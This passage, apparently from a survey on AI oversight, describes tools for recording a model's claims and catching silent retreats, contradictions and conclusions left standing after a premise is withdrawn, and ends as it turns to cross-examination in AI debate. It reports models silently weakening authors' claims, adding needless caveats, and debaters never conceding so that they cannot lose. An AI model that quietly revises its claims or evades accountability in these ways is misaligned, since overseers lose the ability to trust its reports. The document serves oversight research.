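| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The wording of the request strongly affected how many qualifications the models added. When asked only to polish a paragraph, every model used about as many as the authors had, even if the prompt mentioned a submission to a leading conference. Models added more when asked for a paragraph that would survive review, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect, so high stakes alone don't explain the behaviour.

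Expected criticism doesn't fully explain the qualifications either. GPT-6 Astra made 0.61 qualifications per 100 words when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review, compared with 0.77 for the peer-review request run at the same time. When asked to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants", it made 0.39.

Actual criticism had a stronger effect on retractions. When models reviewed the paragraph and then revised it in response to their own review, the three most recent GPT models retracted between 11 and 25 percent of the authors' claims in the first round, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2 percent.

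Many of these changes were improvements. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers, which the model hadn't seen. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted, including all 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted. They also agreed that 10 were unnecessary, including all four changes to claims that both considered supported.

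One of the unnecessary changes concerned summaries of research papers for general readers. The paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal eLife simplified the research more, but GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The added qualifications were worse than the retractions. The students checked 60 of them from three models, and both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. So the study shows that models sometimes weaken supported claims, but it found only a handful of cases, and unnecessary caveats were much more common.

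Still, when the researchers deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from the rewrites, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Scores fell more when the deletions were longer, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Four human readers found rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns harder to read than versions that were only polished. They also rated the authors' certainty lower in those rewrites, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35.

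The study measures changes to claims but not whether models announce them. The models had instructions to return only the revised paragraph, so they had nowhere to list what they had changed. Readers can see a phrase such as "we therefore do not claim" in the revised text, but they need the original to notice that "causes" has become "may contribute to".

Defensive writing resembles a motte-and-bailey retreat because the model moves to a claim that is easier to defend. But the model does this before anyone has objected, and the claims it weakens belong to the authors. It also doesn't return to the strong claim within the paragraph, so the rewrite alone contains at most a silent revision. The strong claim may remain elsewhere in the paper. If the authors ask a model to revise only their results section, the abstract can still contain a conclusion that the model has disclaimed in the results.

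## Recording a model's claims and comparing later answers with them

A weakened claim is easy to miss in a long conversation, because the model's first answer may be many screens back. A commitment store solves this if somebody keeps it up to date. In the systems researchers have built, a language model does most of the updating. It splits each answer into claims, stores them, finds the earlier claims relevant to each new one, and decides how they relate. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a shift or make an honest speaker look evasive.

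### Turning an answer into entries

Suppose the model's first message about the memory leak had read in full: "This change eliminates the memory leak and probably won't slow responses. A six-hour test under heavy load will confirm the first point." A useful record would have three entries, each marked as coming from turn 1.

| Standalone claim | Exact words | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The change eliminates the memory leak | "This change eliminates the memory leak" | None |
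| The change won't slow responses | "probably won't slow responses" | "probably" |
| A six-hour test under heavy load will confirm that the change eliminates the leak | "A six-hour test under heavy load will confirm the first point" | Six hours, heavy load |

Each entry contains one assertion, so that the model can later withdraw it without withdrawing the others. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for tracing answers about research papers back to their evidence, also requires each claim to be checkable, faithful to the source and understandable on its own, and stores the exact text that expresses it. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds that the claims should together cover the whole sentence and that no two should be near-paraphrases. Removing paraphrases is sensible within one sentence but risky across turns, since a program could merge "eliminates" with "greatly reduces" and delete the difference that the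 overseer is looking for.

The extracting model needs the earlier conversation to work out what phrases like "the first point" refer to. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe a system that checks a chatbot's statements turn by turn. When they withheld the conversation from the extraction step, accuracy at spotting unsupported turns fell from 81.7 to 77.2 percent on one set of dialogues. They also prompt the model to extract presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted. For example, from "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it records the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique. This matters for retreats, because a model can return to a strong claim without asserting it, as in "now that the leak is gone, you can raise the connection limit".

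Qualifiers need their own column because extraction tends to lose them. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) extracts a sentence's hedges, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "there's a chance", as a separate list. Many fact-checking prompts don't need hedges. When Tang and colleagues checked their RankJudge conversations against source documents, they told the extracting model to ignore hedges and to skip statements like "that earlier answer was wrong". Those instructions suit fact-checking, but an overseer who used them would lose both the hedges and the explicit retractions.

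A model that extracts claims from an answer can also correct them while copying. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the extractor to take each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong or contradictory. The same prompt limits the extractor to ten claims per answer. A long code review can easily contain more, and the model that wrote it could later change any of the unrecorded claims without the record showing it.

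Comparing every claim with every other one soon becomes impractical. Lewis and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.9 claims per turn. At that rate, twenty answers contain 78 claims, which form 3,003 pairs. A classifier that wrongly flagged one pair in a hundred would raise about 30 false alarms in a single conversation. It is better to compare each new claim only with earlier claims retrieved on the same subject, although any claim the search misses will not be compared.

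To compare later answers with recorded claims, developers often use a small classifier that labels whether one piece of text supports or contradicts another. *SKG-Eval* (2026) lists three common failures of these classifiers in long conversations: they miss a changed number in an otherwise identical sentence, contradictions between sentences that share few words, and evidence buried in a long history. Storing short claims helps only with the last problem.

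### A store kept by a language model

Robinson and colleagues had a language model keep a full commitment store during live debates. The debaters wrote ordinary sentences, a model labelled each sentence as one of Prakken's six moves, and further model calls updated the speaker's store to match.

The 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, which used GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium in one of three configurations. A debater lost by retracting its opening claim or conceding the opponent's, and a debate with no result after 40 turns was a draw. Crowdworkers separately compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. The ranking by debate results differed sharply from the ranking by persuasiveness, as these five debaters show.

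| Debater | Crowd ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, several agents with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, several agents with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The crowd placed all nine AI systems above every student. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent arguments aren't necessarily sound. That may well be true, but the formal ranking is weak evidence for it because no independent judge read the debates. Each model judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost the debate, and its instructions described those as the least persuasive moves. A model that never admitted defeat could not lose, however badly it argued, so the ranking reflects both skill and unwillingness to concede. That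 is a serious fault in a system meant to hold speakers to their claims. Some pairings also never took place, and the basic Mistral system in second place never faced a human.

The labelling step was far from reliable. Robinson and colleagues tested it on 60 sentences, ten for each move, and scored it with F1. This measure combines precision, the share of a program's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it flags:

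F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. All three models averaged between about 0.60 and 0.62 over the six moves. Much of the error came from confusing *why* with *question*. Neither move changes the speaker's store, but the confusion matters for detecting evasion because, after a *why*, the other side must defend its claim or retract it. When the researchers left out both moves, GPT-4o's score rose to about 0.75. Some of the remaining mistakes would still corrupt the store, for instance if the model mistook a retraction for a new claim and left the old claim in place.

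### Looking for contradictions

VISTA also stores claims, but for a different purpose. It checks each new claim against a reference document and the claims it has already stored. If it can't verify a claim, it labels it as contradicted, lacking evidence, an opinion or personal experience, or a form of "I don't know". It then stores the verified claims and the opinions and discards the rest.

Dropping unsupported claims makes sense for measuring whether a chatbot sticks to its documents, but not for checking whether its later answers contradict its earlier claims. Unsupported claims are often the ones an overseer most needs to track. If no document supports "the change eliminates the leak", VISTA drops the claim for lack of evidence, leaving no record to compare with a later answer. Prakken's rules would keep the claim simply because the model asserted it.

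Lewis and colleagues tested contradiction detection on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one. By default, VISTA judges each claim without rereading the conversation. The researchers also tried adding the full conversation, with and without the stored claims, and compared these versions with a direct judge, a model that reads the dialogue and gives a verdict. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

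| Model | VISTA, default | With conversation | With conversation, no stored claims | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

With the default version, GPT-5 caught only 38 of the 250 contradictions. Claims that contradict each other in the conversation can look compatible in isolation. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, one claim puts the assistant's brother in the city and the other outside it. The two could describe different brothers, unless the conversation makes clear that there is only one. When GPT-5 could read the conversation, it caught 216 contradictions and raised 36 false alarms. As a direct judge, it caught 217 contradictions and raised 20 false alarms.

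Splitting the dialogue into claims caused GPT-5 to raise more false alarms, with no real gain in detection. The stored claims helped DeepSeek-V3 much more, raising its score from 50.0 to 72.7. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so a record of claims may do little to help current models notice contradictions. The record can still help an overseer check a verdict, since the two conflicting entries are easier to inspect than a long transcript.

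A poor judge can also get a fairly high F1 score. Llama scored 67.0, but a program that called every dialogue contradictory would score 66.7 on this test. Llama came close to doing that, wrongly flagging 219 of the 250 dialogues that had no contradictions.

Contradictions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in a test where half the dialogues contain one. Suppose 50 conversations in 1,000 contain one and GPT-5's error rates stay the same. The direct judge would flag about 119 conversations, 43 of them correctly. VISTA with the conversation would flag about 180, also 43 of them correctly. With either method, an overseer would have to read the flagged passages before accusing a model of anything.

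### Why a retreat looks consistent

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The change eliminates the leak" entails "the change reduces the leak under normal load", because eliminating a leak reduces it under any load. Both statements can be true together, so even a perfect contradiction check wouldn't flag them. In everyday speech, "reduces" suggests "but doesn't eliminate", so a judge that considers what people usually mean may object, but the model can always reply that it never said that.

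Both stores would treat the retreat as supported. VISTA can use a stored claim to verify a later one, and it checks for contradictions only when verification fails. If "eliminates" is in the store, "reduces" is verified and never reaches the contradiction check. PERSUASIO discards a new claim that the store already entails, so it would not record the weaker claim. Neither store would show that the speaker had changed position.

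A better check would test entailment in both directions, from the old claim to the new one and back again.

| Old entails new? | New entails old? | Relation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same claim | None |
| Yes | No | The new claim is weaker | Ask whether the old claim still stands |
| No | Yes | The new claim is stronger | Look for new support |
| No | No | Contradictory, or just different | Check for a contradiction |

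In the memory-leak dialogue, the turn 3 claim follows from the turn 1 claim, but the reverse test fails because a leak can shrink without disappearing. The check therefore reports that the claim has weakened. On turn 5, "the leak is fixed" is equivalent to the original claim and stronger than the turn 3 claim. With no new support in between, the two results together suggest a motte-and-bailey retreat.

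The check can miss a claim that shifts in small steps. A model might move from "eliminates" to "all but eliminates", then to "greatly reduces", then to "reduces", and a lenient classifier could treat each consecutive pair as equivalent. Comparing each new claim with the original as well as the previous one avoids this.

The result also depends on how the extractor recorded the scope. If it had included the test conditions and stored the first entry as "the change eliminates the leak under heavy load", then "reduces the leak under normal load" would follow only if we also assume that the change works at least as well under lighter load. The classifier might then treat the two as different claims and miss the retreat.

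The most troublesome false alarms come from ordinary reasoning, because the conclusion of a valid deduction is usually weaker than its premises. If a model's answer states that every file is in the backup and then adds that the mail database is therefore safe, the check reports a weakened claim, even though the second statement is just a useful consequence of the first. Summaries that leave out detail and direct answers to narrow questions, such as "does this help under normal load?", trigger the same report.

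Comparing later answers with recorded claims also flags honest revisions, including changes that the user asked for. *SKG-Eval* describes a user who replaces a slogan about fuelling the day with one about relaxing. The assistant follows the instruction, so its later answers conflict with the old slogan, and the system therefore removes that slogan from the set of claims it compares. An overseer's record should keep the old entry and mark it as replaced, since someone may later need to know what the model originally said.

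Most of these alarms disappear if the check reports a weakened claim only when the model hasn't announced a change and is either answering a challenge to the stronger claim or presenting the weaker one as a restatement. For example, "As I stated, the change reduces the leak under normal load" presents the weaker claim as a restatement and doesn't announce a change. The narrower rule misses models that weaken a claim before anyone objects, as the GPT models did in Liao and colleagues' rewriting experiment.

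Some shifts get past either form of the check. If a model repeats "The backup is complete" but has changed what it means by "complete", the two sentences still entail each other. The check also misses moving the goalposts, because the claim itself stays the same. If a model replaces a claim about memory with a true but unrelated claim about processor load, the check will show only that the two claims are different.

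None of the systems described here runs the two-way test in this form, so the test's error rates are unknown. The safest response to a flag would be to ask the model a question, such as "On turn 1 you wrote that the change eliminates the leak. Do you still claim that?" A false alarm then leads only to an extra question, and a clear answer goes into the store. The question should be neutral, since many models abandon correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt.

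### Asking a judge to find the shift

A judge model that reads the whole conversation may notice a weakened claim without any formal test. RankJudge measures this skill. For its self-contradiction fault, Tang and colleagues told the generating model to weaken or reframe an earlier claim in new wording, so that no two sentences obviously clashed. Changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors" is like the change from "eliminates" to "reduces", because the stronger wording entails the weaker one but not the reverse. In the matching clean conversation, the assistant had to keep its claims at the same strength or say openly what had changed and why.

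Twenty-one judges compared conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. To get credit, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the faulty turn and which of seven types of fault it contained. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, GPT-5.5 second and gpt-oss-20b last.

According to the appendices, the generator produced 132 self-contradiction pairs, of which 96 passed the automatic checks. The judges were unanimous, whether right or wrong, on only two of those 96, so almost every shifted qualifier misled some judges but not others. For invented answers to unanswerable questions, they were unanimous on 52 of 156. After two further rounds of filtering, 88 self-contradiction pairs remained. These counts don't give a detection rate, because a pair that twenty judges got right and one got wrong counts the same as a pair that one got right and twenty got wrong.

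Weak judges overused the label "evasion". The worst of them chose it 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was within two points of the true share for every type of fault. Many of the faults that the weakest judges called evasion were self-contradictions. An overseer given the wrong label would naturally ask again for a checkable answer, which a model that has retreated to "reduces the leak under normal load" can easily supply. To address a self-contradiction, the overseer would instead need to compare the two claims.

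Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Three of the prompts told it explicitly that a contradiction on a side issue still counts as a contradiction, not as evasion. None of the four raised its score to that of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt. The researchers recommend changing the judge rather than its prompt.

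A judge's rank also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and came second on it. On a smaller set written by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both, so its lead is more convincing.

The main test is easier than real oversight in one respect, because the judge sees two conversations and is told that exactly one contains a single fault. An overseer normally has one conversation, which may contain several faults or none. When judges scored conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the clean ones more than four points higher on average than the faulty ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than one point, which is too small to help much in deciding which transcripts to read.

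### When the record itself is wrong

Simple factual claims are easier to record accurately than claims that depend on strength and scope. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand against the answers they came from. Only one contained a factual error, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The answers described people, places and scientific subjects, where a name or date is either right or wrong. Even when three trained annotators in Lewis and colleagues' study edited the same machine-made lists, their final lists of claims overlapped by only 75 percent on average.

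Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, show that a model can misread the strength of a position. They gave a model one of 112 debatable propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position. In a second call, with no access to the first, the same model read the argument and chose the position it expressed. With the standard prompts, GPT-4.1 did best of the nine models, recovering the original position 68.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59.3 percent of the time.

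Moderate positions were the hardest to recover. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6 percent of the time but "agree" only 14.7 percent, and the most common error was to turn a moderate position into the extreme one on the same side. Asking GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party, with more reasoning, raised its overall recovery rate to 77.5 percent but made it worse at recovering neutral positions.

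Either step could cause such an error, since the first call may write an argument that is too strong or the second may misread a faithful one. To find out which step was responsible, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned position was "agree", the majority of readers took each of the 20 arguments as disagreeing, so the writing step had already reversed the position. When it was "disagree", GPT-5.4 consistently read the arguments as "disagree strongly" but the majority of readers never did, so that error came from the extraction step.

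Overall, GPT-5.4's readings matched the human majority 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for individual readers. The comparison somewhat favours the readers, because their votes helped form the majority, and it covers only one proposition. Choosing from five labels is also cruder than copying a claim. Still, the experiment shows that an extractor can alter a position that most people read correctly.

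The direction of the extractor's errors matters to an overseer as much as their size. If the extractor records "the change should reduce the leak" as "the change eliminates the leak", a model that later repeats its original claim will appear to have retreated. If the extractor weakens the claim, a real retreat will look like consistency. All nine models in *Stance Drift* strengthened moderate positions more often than they softened extreme ones, so false retreats may be more common than missed ones. Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes mistook a cautiously worded argument in favour of a proposition for one against it, so a careful speaker could appear the least consistent.

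The column of exact words protects against this. Software can search the standalone versions, but the overseer should compare the original sentences in context before accusing a model of shifting. The overseer could also show the model each entry and ask whether it is accurate before challenging any claim. The model's agreement wouldn't prove the entry accurate, because some models in Wu's experiment accepted a false account of a choice they had just made.

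## Finding the conclusions that rest on a withdrawn claim

Some contradictions involve three or more claims at once, so a program that compares claims in pairs can't find them. Suppose a model makes these statements at different points in a conversation about a software release:

1. Every build the team deployed passed the load test.
2. The team deployed build 7.
3. Build 7 failed the load test.

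Any two of these claims can be true together. If 1 and 2 are true, build 7 passed. If 1 and 3 are true, the team never deployed build 7. If 2 and 3 are true, the team deployed at least one build that had failed. The contradiction appears only when all three claims are considered together, so an entailment test on each pair would classify them as different but not contradictory.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that larger sets can have the same problem. For any *N* of 3 or more, there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. For example, if three meetings have only two time slots, someone could claim of each pair of meetings that they take place at different times. Any two of those claims can be true together, but all three would need a third slot.

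Checking every group of three soon becomes impractical. The 78 claims in twenty typical answers form 76,076 groups of three, and a conflict might involve four claims or ten. Splitting the claims into batches doesn't solve this, because each batch can be consistent on its own while claims from different batches conflict.

It is more practical to test the whole set and, if it is inconsistent, narrow it down to a minimal conflict, which is a group of claims that can't all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three statements about build 7 are an example. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan use a language model to judge whether a group is consistent, and repeatedly split the group to find the conflict. If every judgement were correct, finding a conflict of *k* claims among *n* would take on the order of *k* log *n* judgements, so finding a three-claim conflict among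 78 claims would take tens of judgements. Language models make mistakes, though, and their accuracy can fall as the group grows.

### Testing answers with a solver

A logic solver can replace the judge if something first translates the claims into formulas. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, test this on case files, each of which contains a set of premises and several related questions. For each question, a model says whether the premises prove a statement, refute it, or leave it unknown. The method then has four steps:

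1. Translate the answer into a commitment. "Proved" adds the statement to the record, "refuted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. Ask the solver whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together.
3. If they can't, get a conflicting subset from the solver.
4. Show that subset to the model and ask for a repair. The model can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment, or retract an earlier one. The method prefers repairs that retract the fewest earlier commitments.

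For build 7, let D stand for "the team deployed build 7" and P for "build 7 passed". The three statements become "if D then P", "D" and "not P". D and P can each be true or false, and none of the four combinations makes all three formulas true. Solvers can detect such contradictions in much larger sets of formulas without trying every combination.

The benchmark has 390 case files covering relational puzzles, schedules, policy rules and cases with missing information. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, with running time relative to direct answers.

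| Method | Correct answers | Question sets with consistent answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check, no repair | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Across five models, checking and repair raised the average share of consistent sets from 52 to 91 percent. Voting produced slightly more correct answers than the solver method but left over a third of the sets inconsistent, because it settles each question separately. A consistent set can still be wrong, and the solver can detect that answers conflict but can't identify which one is false.

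A model could also evade questions by answering "unknown" to everything and still score perfectly on consistency. Salla and colleagues checked two models for this and found that "unknown" made up 16 to 19 percent of answers both with and without the solver.

Translation is the weak point. Two annotators compared a sample of the extracted commitments with the models' answers and found 91 to 95 percent correct, depending on the type of case, though the paper gives inconsistent sample sizes for this check. The errors included irrelevant variables, missing facts and one statement with an unclear negation. If about 7 percent of translations are wrong and the errors are independent, roughly 30 percent of five-answer sets and more than three-quarters of twenty-answer conversations contain at least one error.

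According to Salla and colleagues, the system defaulted to "unknown" after every failed translation in the sample. They describe this as conservative, and it protects a model from false accusations. But an "unknown" adds nothing to the record, so it can also hide a contradiction. If the system fails to translate "build 7 failed the load test", the other two statements are consistent and the solver reports no problem. The case files also have explicit premises and only three possible answers, so ordinary conversation would probably be harder to translate. A translator that uses one symbol for both senses of "complete" would reproduce the equivocation from the backup example in the logic.

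The repair step needs to change before an overseer could use it. It may revise an answer that the user has already read, which would be a silent revision if the user weren't notified. The software should instead show the model the conflicting claims, ask which one it withdraws, and record the reply as an open retraction.

### Mapping what each claim rests on

When a model withdraws a claim, its remaining claims may now be consistent, but some may have lost their only support. For example, if the model recommended releasing build 7 because of a test result and later withdraws that result, the recommendation doesn't contradict anything. Finding such conclusions requires the record to include the reasons for each claim.

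*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps these reasons in a *dependency map*, which links every claim to the claims that support it. A language model called the interpreter labels each message with one or more of eight operations, and ordinary software then updates the map. The examples below are invented.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "Build 7 passed the load test." | Adds an active claim with no supports |
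| Hypothesize | "So it can probably handle Monday's traffic." | Adds an active claim and links it to its supports |
| Support | "It also coped on the staging server." | Adds a support to an existing claim |
| Undermine | "The test used only half of Monday's traffic." | Records an objection and marks an active claim as weakened |
| Revise | "I was wrong, build 7 didn't pass." | Marks the claim as abandoned |
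| Expand awareness | "The database alert might really be about the cache." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we release build 7." | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | "Why did traffic triple overnight?" | Adds an open question |

Each claim is therefore active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Active and resolved claims are in good standing. In a debugging conversation the researchers wrote as a test, one engineer suggests that a failing cache is causing login errors. The suggestion becomes weakened when another engineer notices that the error messages read "token expired", which a cache failure wouldn't produce. It becomes abandoned two turns later, when she rules it out.

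Before accepting a new statement, the software finds that statement's entry in the map and follows the links to its supports, then to their supports, and so on. The statement is grounded only if every claim the software reaches is in good standing. After a retraction, the software follows the links in the opposite direction, from the withdrawn claim to everything that rests on it.

Suppose the model withdraws TEST, one of four claims from the conversation about build 7, because the test log turns out to belong to build 6.

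| Claim | Rests on | Standing after the retraction | Result of the support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST: build 7 passed the load test | Nothing else | Abandoned | Fails |
| CAPACITY: build 7 can handle Monday's traffic | TEST | Active | Fails at TEST |
| RELEASE: the team should release build 7 on Monday | CAPACITY | Active | Fails at TEST |
| DOCS: the manual covers build 7 | Nothing else | Active | Passes |

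The reverse walk starts at TEST and finds CAPACITY, then continues from CAPACITY and finds RELEASE. Stopping after one step would miss RELEASE, the recommendation the team is about to act on. DOCS has no link to TEST, so the software leaves it alone. The walk reports CAPACITY and RELEASE but doesn't change their standing, because losing a support doesn't make a claim false.

The support check can reject a claim that an independent reason still justifies. Suppose CAPACITY also rested on a trial in which a tenth of the company's users ran build 7 for a week. The trial alone might be enough to justify CAPACITY, but the claim would still fail because the check requires every recorded support to stand. Chris Reed found a similar flaw in Walton and Krabbe's rule about linked premises. Giving each independent argument its own entries in the map, all the way up to the recommendation, avoids the problem,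 but only if the interpreter notices that the arguments are independent.

No operation restores a weakened or abandoned claim. A speaker who wants to rely on it again has to make a new entry with its own supports, so the record shows the return to a withdrawn claim. But if the model repeats "build 7 passed the load test" and the interpreter labels this as an observation, the new entry is active and needs no support. An overseer should therefore look for new entries that repeat abandoned claims.

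The map can also miss silent revisions. The "revise" operation applies when a speaker explicitly retracts or contradicts a claim. An implicit restatement with a new value counts as another observation. If a model moves from "eliminates the leak" to "reduces the leak" without saying so, both claims could stay active. The map is most useful after someone has obtained a clear retraction.

### What the guarantee covers

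He, Hu and colleagues prove that the support check accepts a statement exactly when all of its recorded supports, direct and indirect, are in good standing. They also prove that the reverse walk finds every claim with a recorded path to the withdrawn one, and no others. Both procedures run in time at most proportional to the size of the map, and neither needs a language model. The proofs don't cover links that the interpreter missed or invented.

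The researchers tested the reverse walk on 64 questions about investigation files, using the correct dependencies supplied with them. As expected from the proof, the walk found exactly the right set of dependent steps every time, while a one-step search did so 13 times. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain. When it saw a whole file of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and added one extra step in each of the other three. On these files, the map's main advantage is that it is predictable and takes little compute.

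The main result comes from the fact-consolidation part of MemoryAgentBench, a test of memory in AI systems. This part presents a long stream of numbered facts, replaces 35 to 40 percent of them later in the stream, and requires the current values as answers. Single-hop questions need one fact, and multi-hop questions need a chain of them. The baseline searched the whole stream for relevant facts and gave the model the 50 best matches. Across five models, using the map instead of the baseline raised single-hop accuracy from 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98 and multi-hop accuracy from 0.04–0.13 to 0.64–0.74.

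The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained the most, going from 0.46 to 0.98 on single-hop questions, while GPT-4o went from 0.95 to 0.98. Another experiment kept the baseline's search but removed the replaced facts before searching. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised single-hop accuracy from 0.71 to 0.98, so nearly all the benefit on single-hop questions came from keeping track of which facts still stood. Multi-hop accuracy rose only from 0.07 to 0.23, and following the links between facts then raised it to 0.72.

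In those runs, the software read the facts with hand-written templates and treated higher-numbered facts as newer. When GPT-4o filled the map from the raw text instead, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on the three models tested. But the facts are short, uniform sentences such as "The capital of India is New Delhi", which are much easier to interpret than an argument between colleagues.

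The debugging conversation gives a better idea of the difficulty, although it has only 13 turns. Given full definitions and a summary of the current map, four interpreters labelled the operations with F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.91, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest. On the four turns that matter most for catching a shift, where a claim's standing or the range of possibilities changed, its score fell to 0.83 and it identified the exact set of operations only 30 percent of the time. All four interpreters date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

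Gains were also smaller in long, open-ended conversations. On questions where some of the relevant evidence had been revised during the conversation, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with ordinary search. The map made no significant difference on questions where none of the evidence had been revised.

### How models respond when a premise goes

Without a map, the model has to work out which conclusions still hold. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on this. In the simplest task, the model must choose among three candidates, picking whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. After the model answers, the researchers withdraw the priority and ask again.

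All ten models chose correctly almost every time at first. When the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win, they were right 93.1 percent of the time on average. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7 percent of the time. A model that always switched after a withdrawal would score well on the first kind of case and fail the second, so a test needs both.

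Accuracy varied widely between models. When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8 percent of the time and OLMo-2-7B 0.4 percent. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised the average from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. In some explanations, models still treated the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the removal of the candidate. In one case, two Gemma models chose a candidate with 774 points as the highest scorer, although the original candidate had 837.

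Another mistake is to treat an unsupported conclusion as false. If the log belongs to build 6, withdrawing "build 7 passed the load test" leaves open whether it passed. "Build 7 failed" would be a new claim that needs its own evidence. In a logic puzzle where the right answer after the withdrawal was "unknown", Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement couldn't be derived and then answered "false". Park and colleagues chose this example because the models made many errors on it, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

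Models also missed conclusions that still followed from the remaining claims. On the FOLIO logic problems, they answered correctly in 30.9 percent of cases where the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3 percent of cases where it should have become "unknown". These figures are harder to interpret than those for the candidate task, because the models answered only 63 percent of the problems correctly before anything changed.

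The opposite error, keeping a conclusion after its support is withdrawn, may be more common when models track a changing situation. In one task, the model reads that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the researchers withdraw the second report, the model's answer about where Mary is should change from the garden to the kitchen. Models got such cases right 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent when the answer should have stayed the same.

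Telling models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average for answers that should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained on the candidate task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the others, so they may have learned the pattern of one task more than a general habit of reassessment. The study didn't include any leading proprietary models.

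### Conceding a premise and keeping the conclusion

These methods can catch a model that accepts a correction but keeps the conclusions that depended on the original claim. Suppose the model withdraws TEST and later writes "release build 7 on Monday". A solver finds no contradiction, because CAPACITY, RELEASE and DOCS can all be true without TEST. Even if the model had said that build 7 failed the test, recommending its release would be unwise but not contradictory.

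The solver can help if the record also contains a rule such as "the team should release only builds that passed the load test". If the model then admits that build 7 failed, its admission, the rule and the recommendation form a minimal conflict, and the model has to give up one of them. If the model only withdraws the claim that build 7 passed, there is no contradiction for the solver to find. The dependency map still shows that the recommendation is affected, because RELEASE rests on TEST through CAPACITY.

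Both approaches depend on what the overseer recorded before the retraction. The best time to ask what a recommendation rests on is when the model makes it. Once the test result is withdrawn, the model has a reason to cite other support, and nobody can tell whether that support played any part in the original recommendation.

Once the model withdraws a premise, the overseer can ask neutrally whether each conclusion found by the reverse walk still stands. The model can withdraw the conclusion or point to other support, which the overseer can check. If it replies that the release never depended on the load test, that contradicts the reason it gave earlier, and the overseer can show it the entry.

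## Cross-examination in AI debate

In the build 7 example, the overseer knew what to ask about because the test log turned out to belong to another build. On an unfamiliar subject, an overseer may not know which of a model's claims are doubtful. In debate, a second AI system has the job of finding them.

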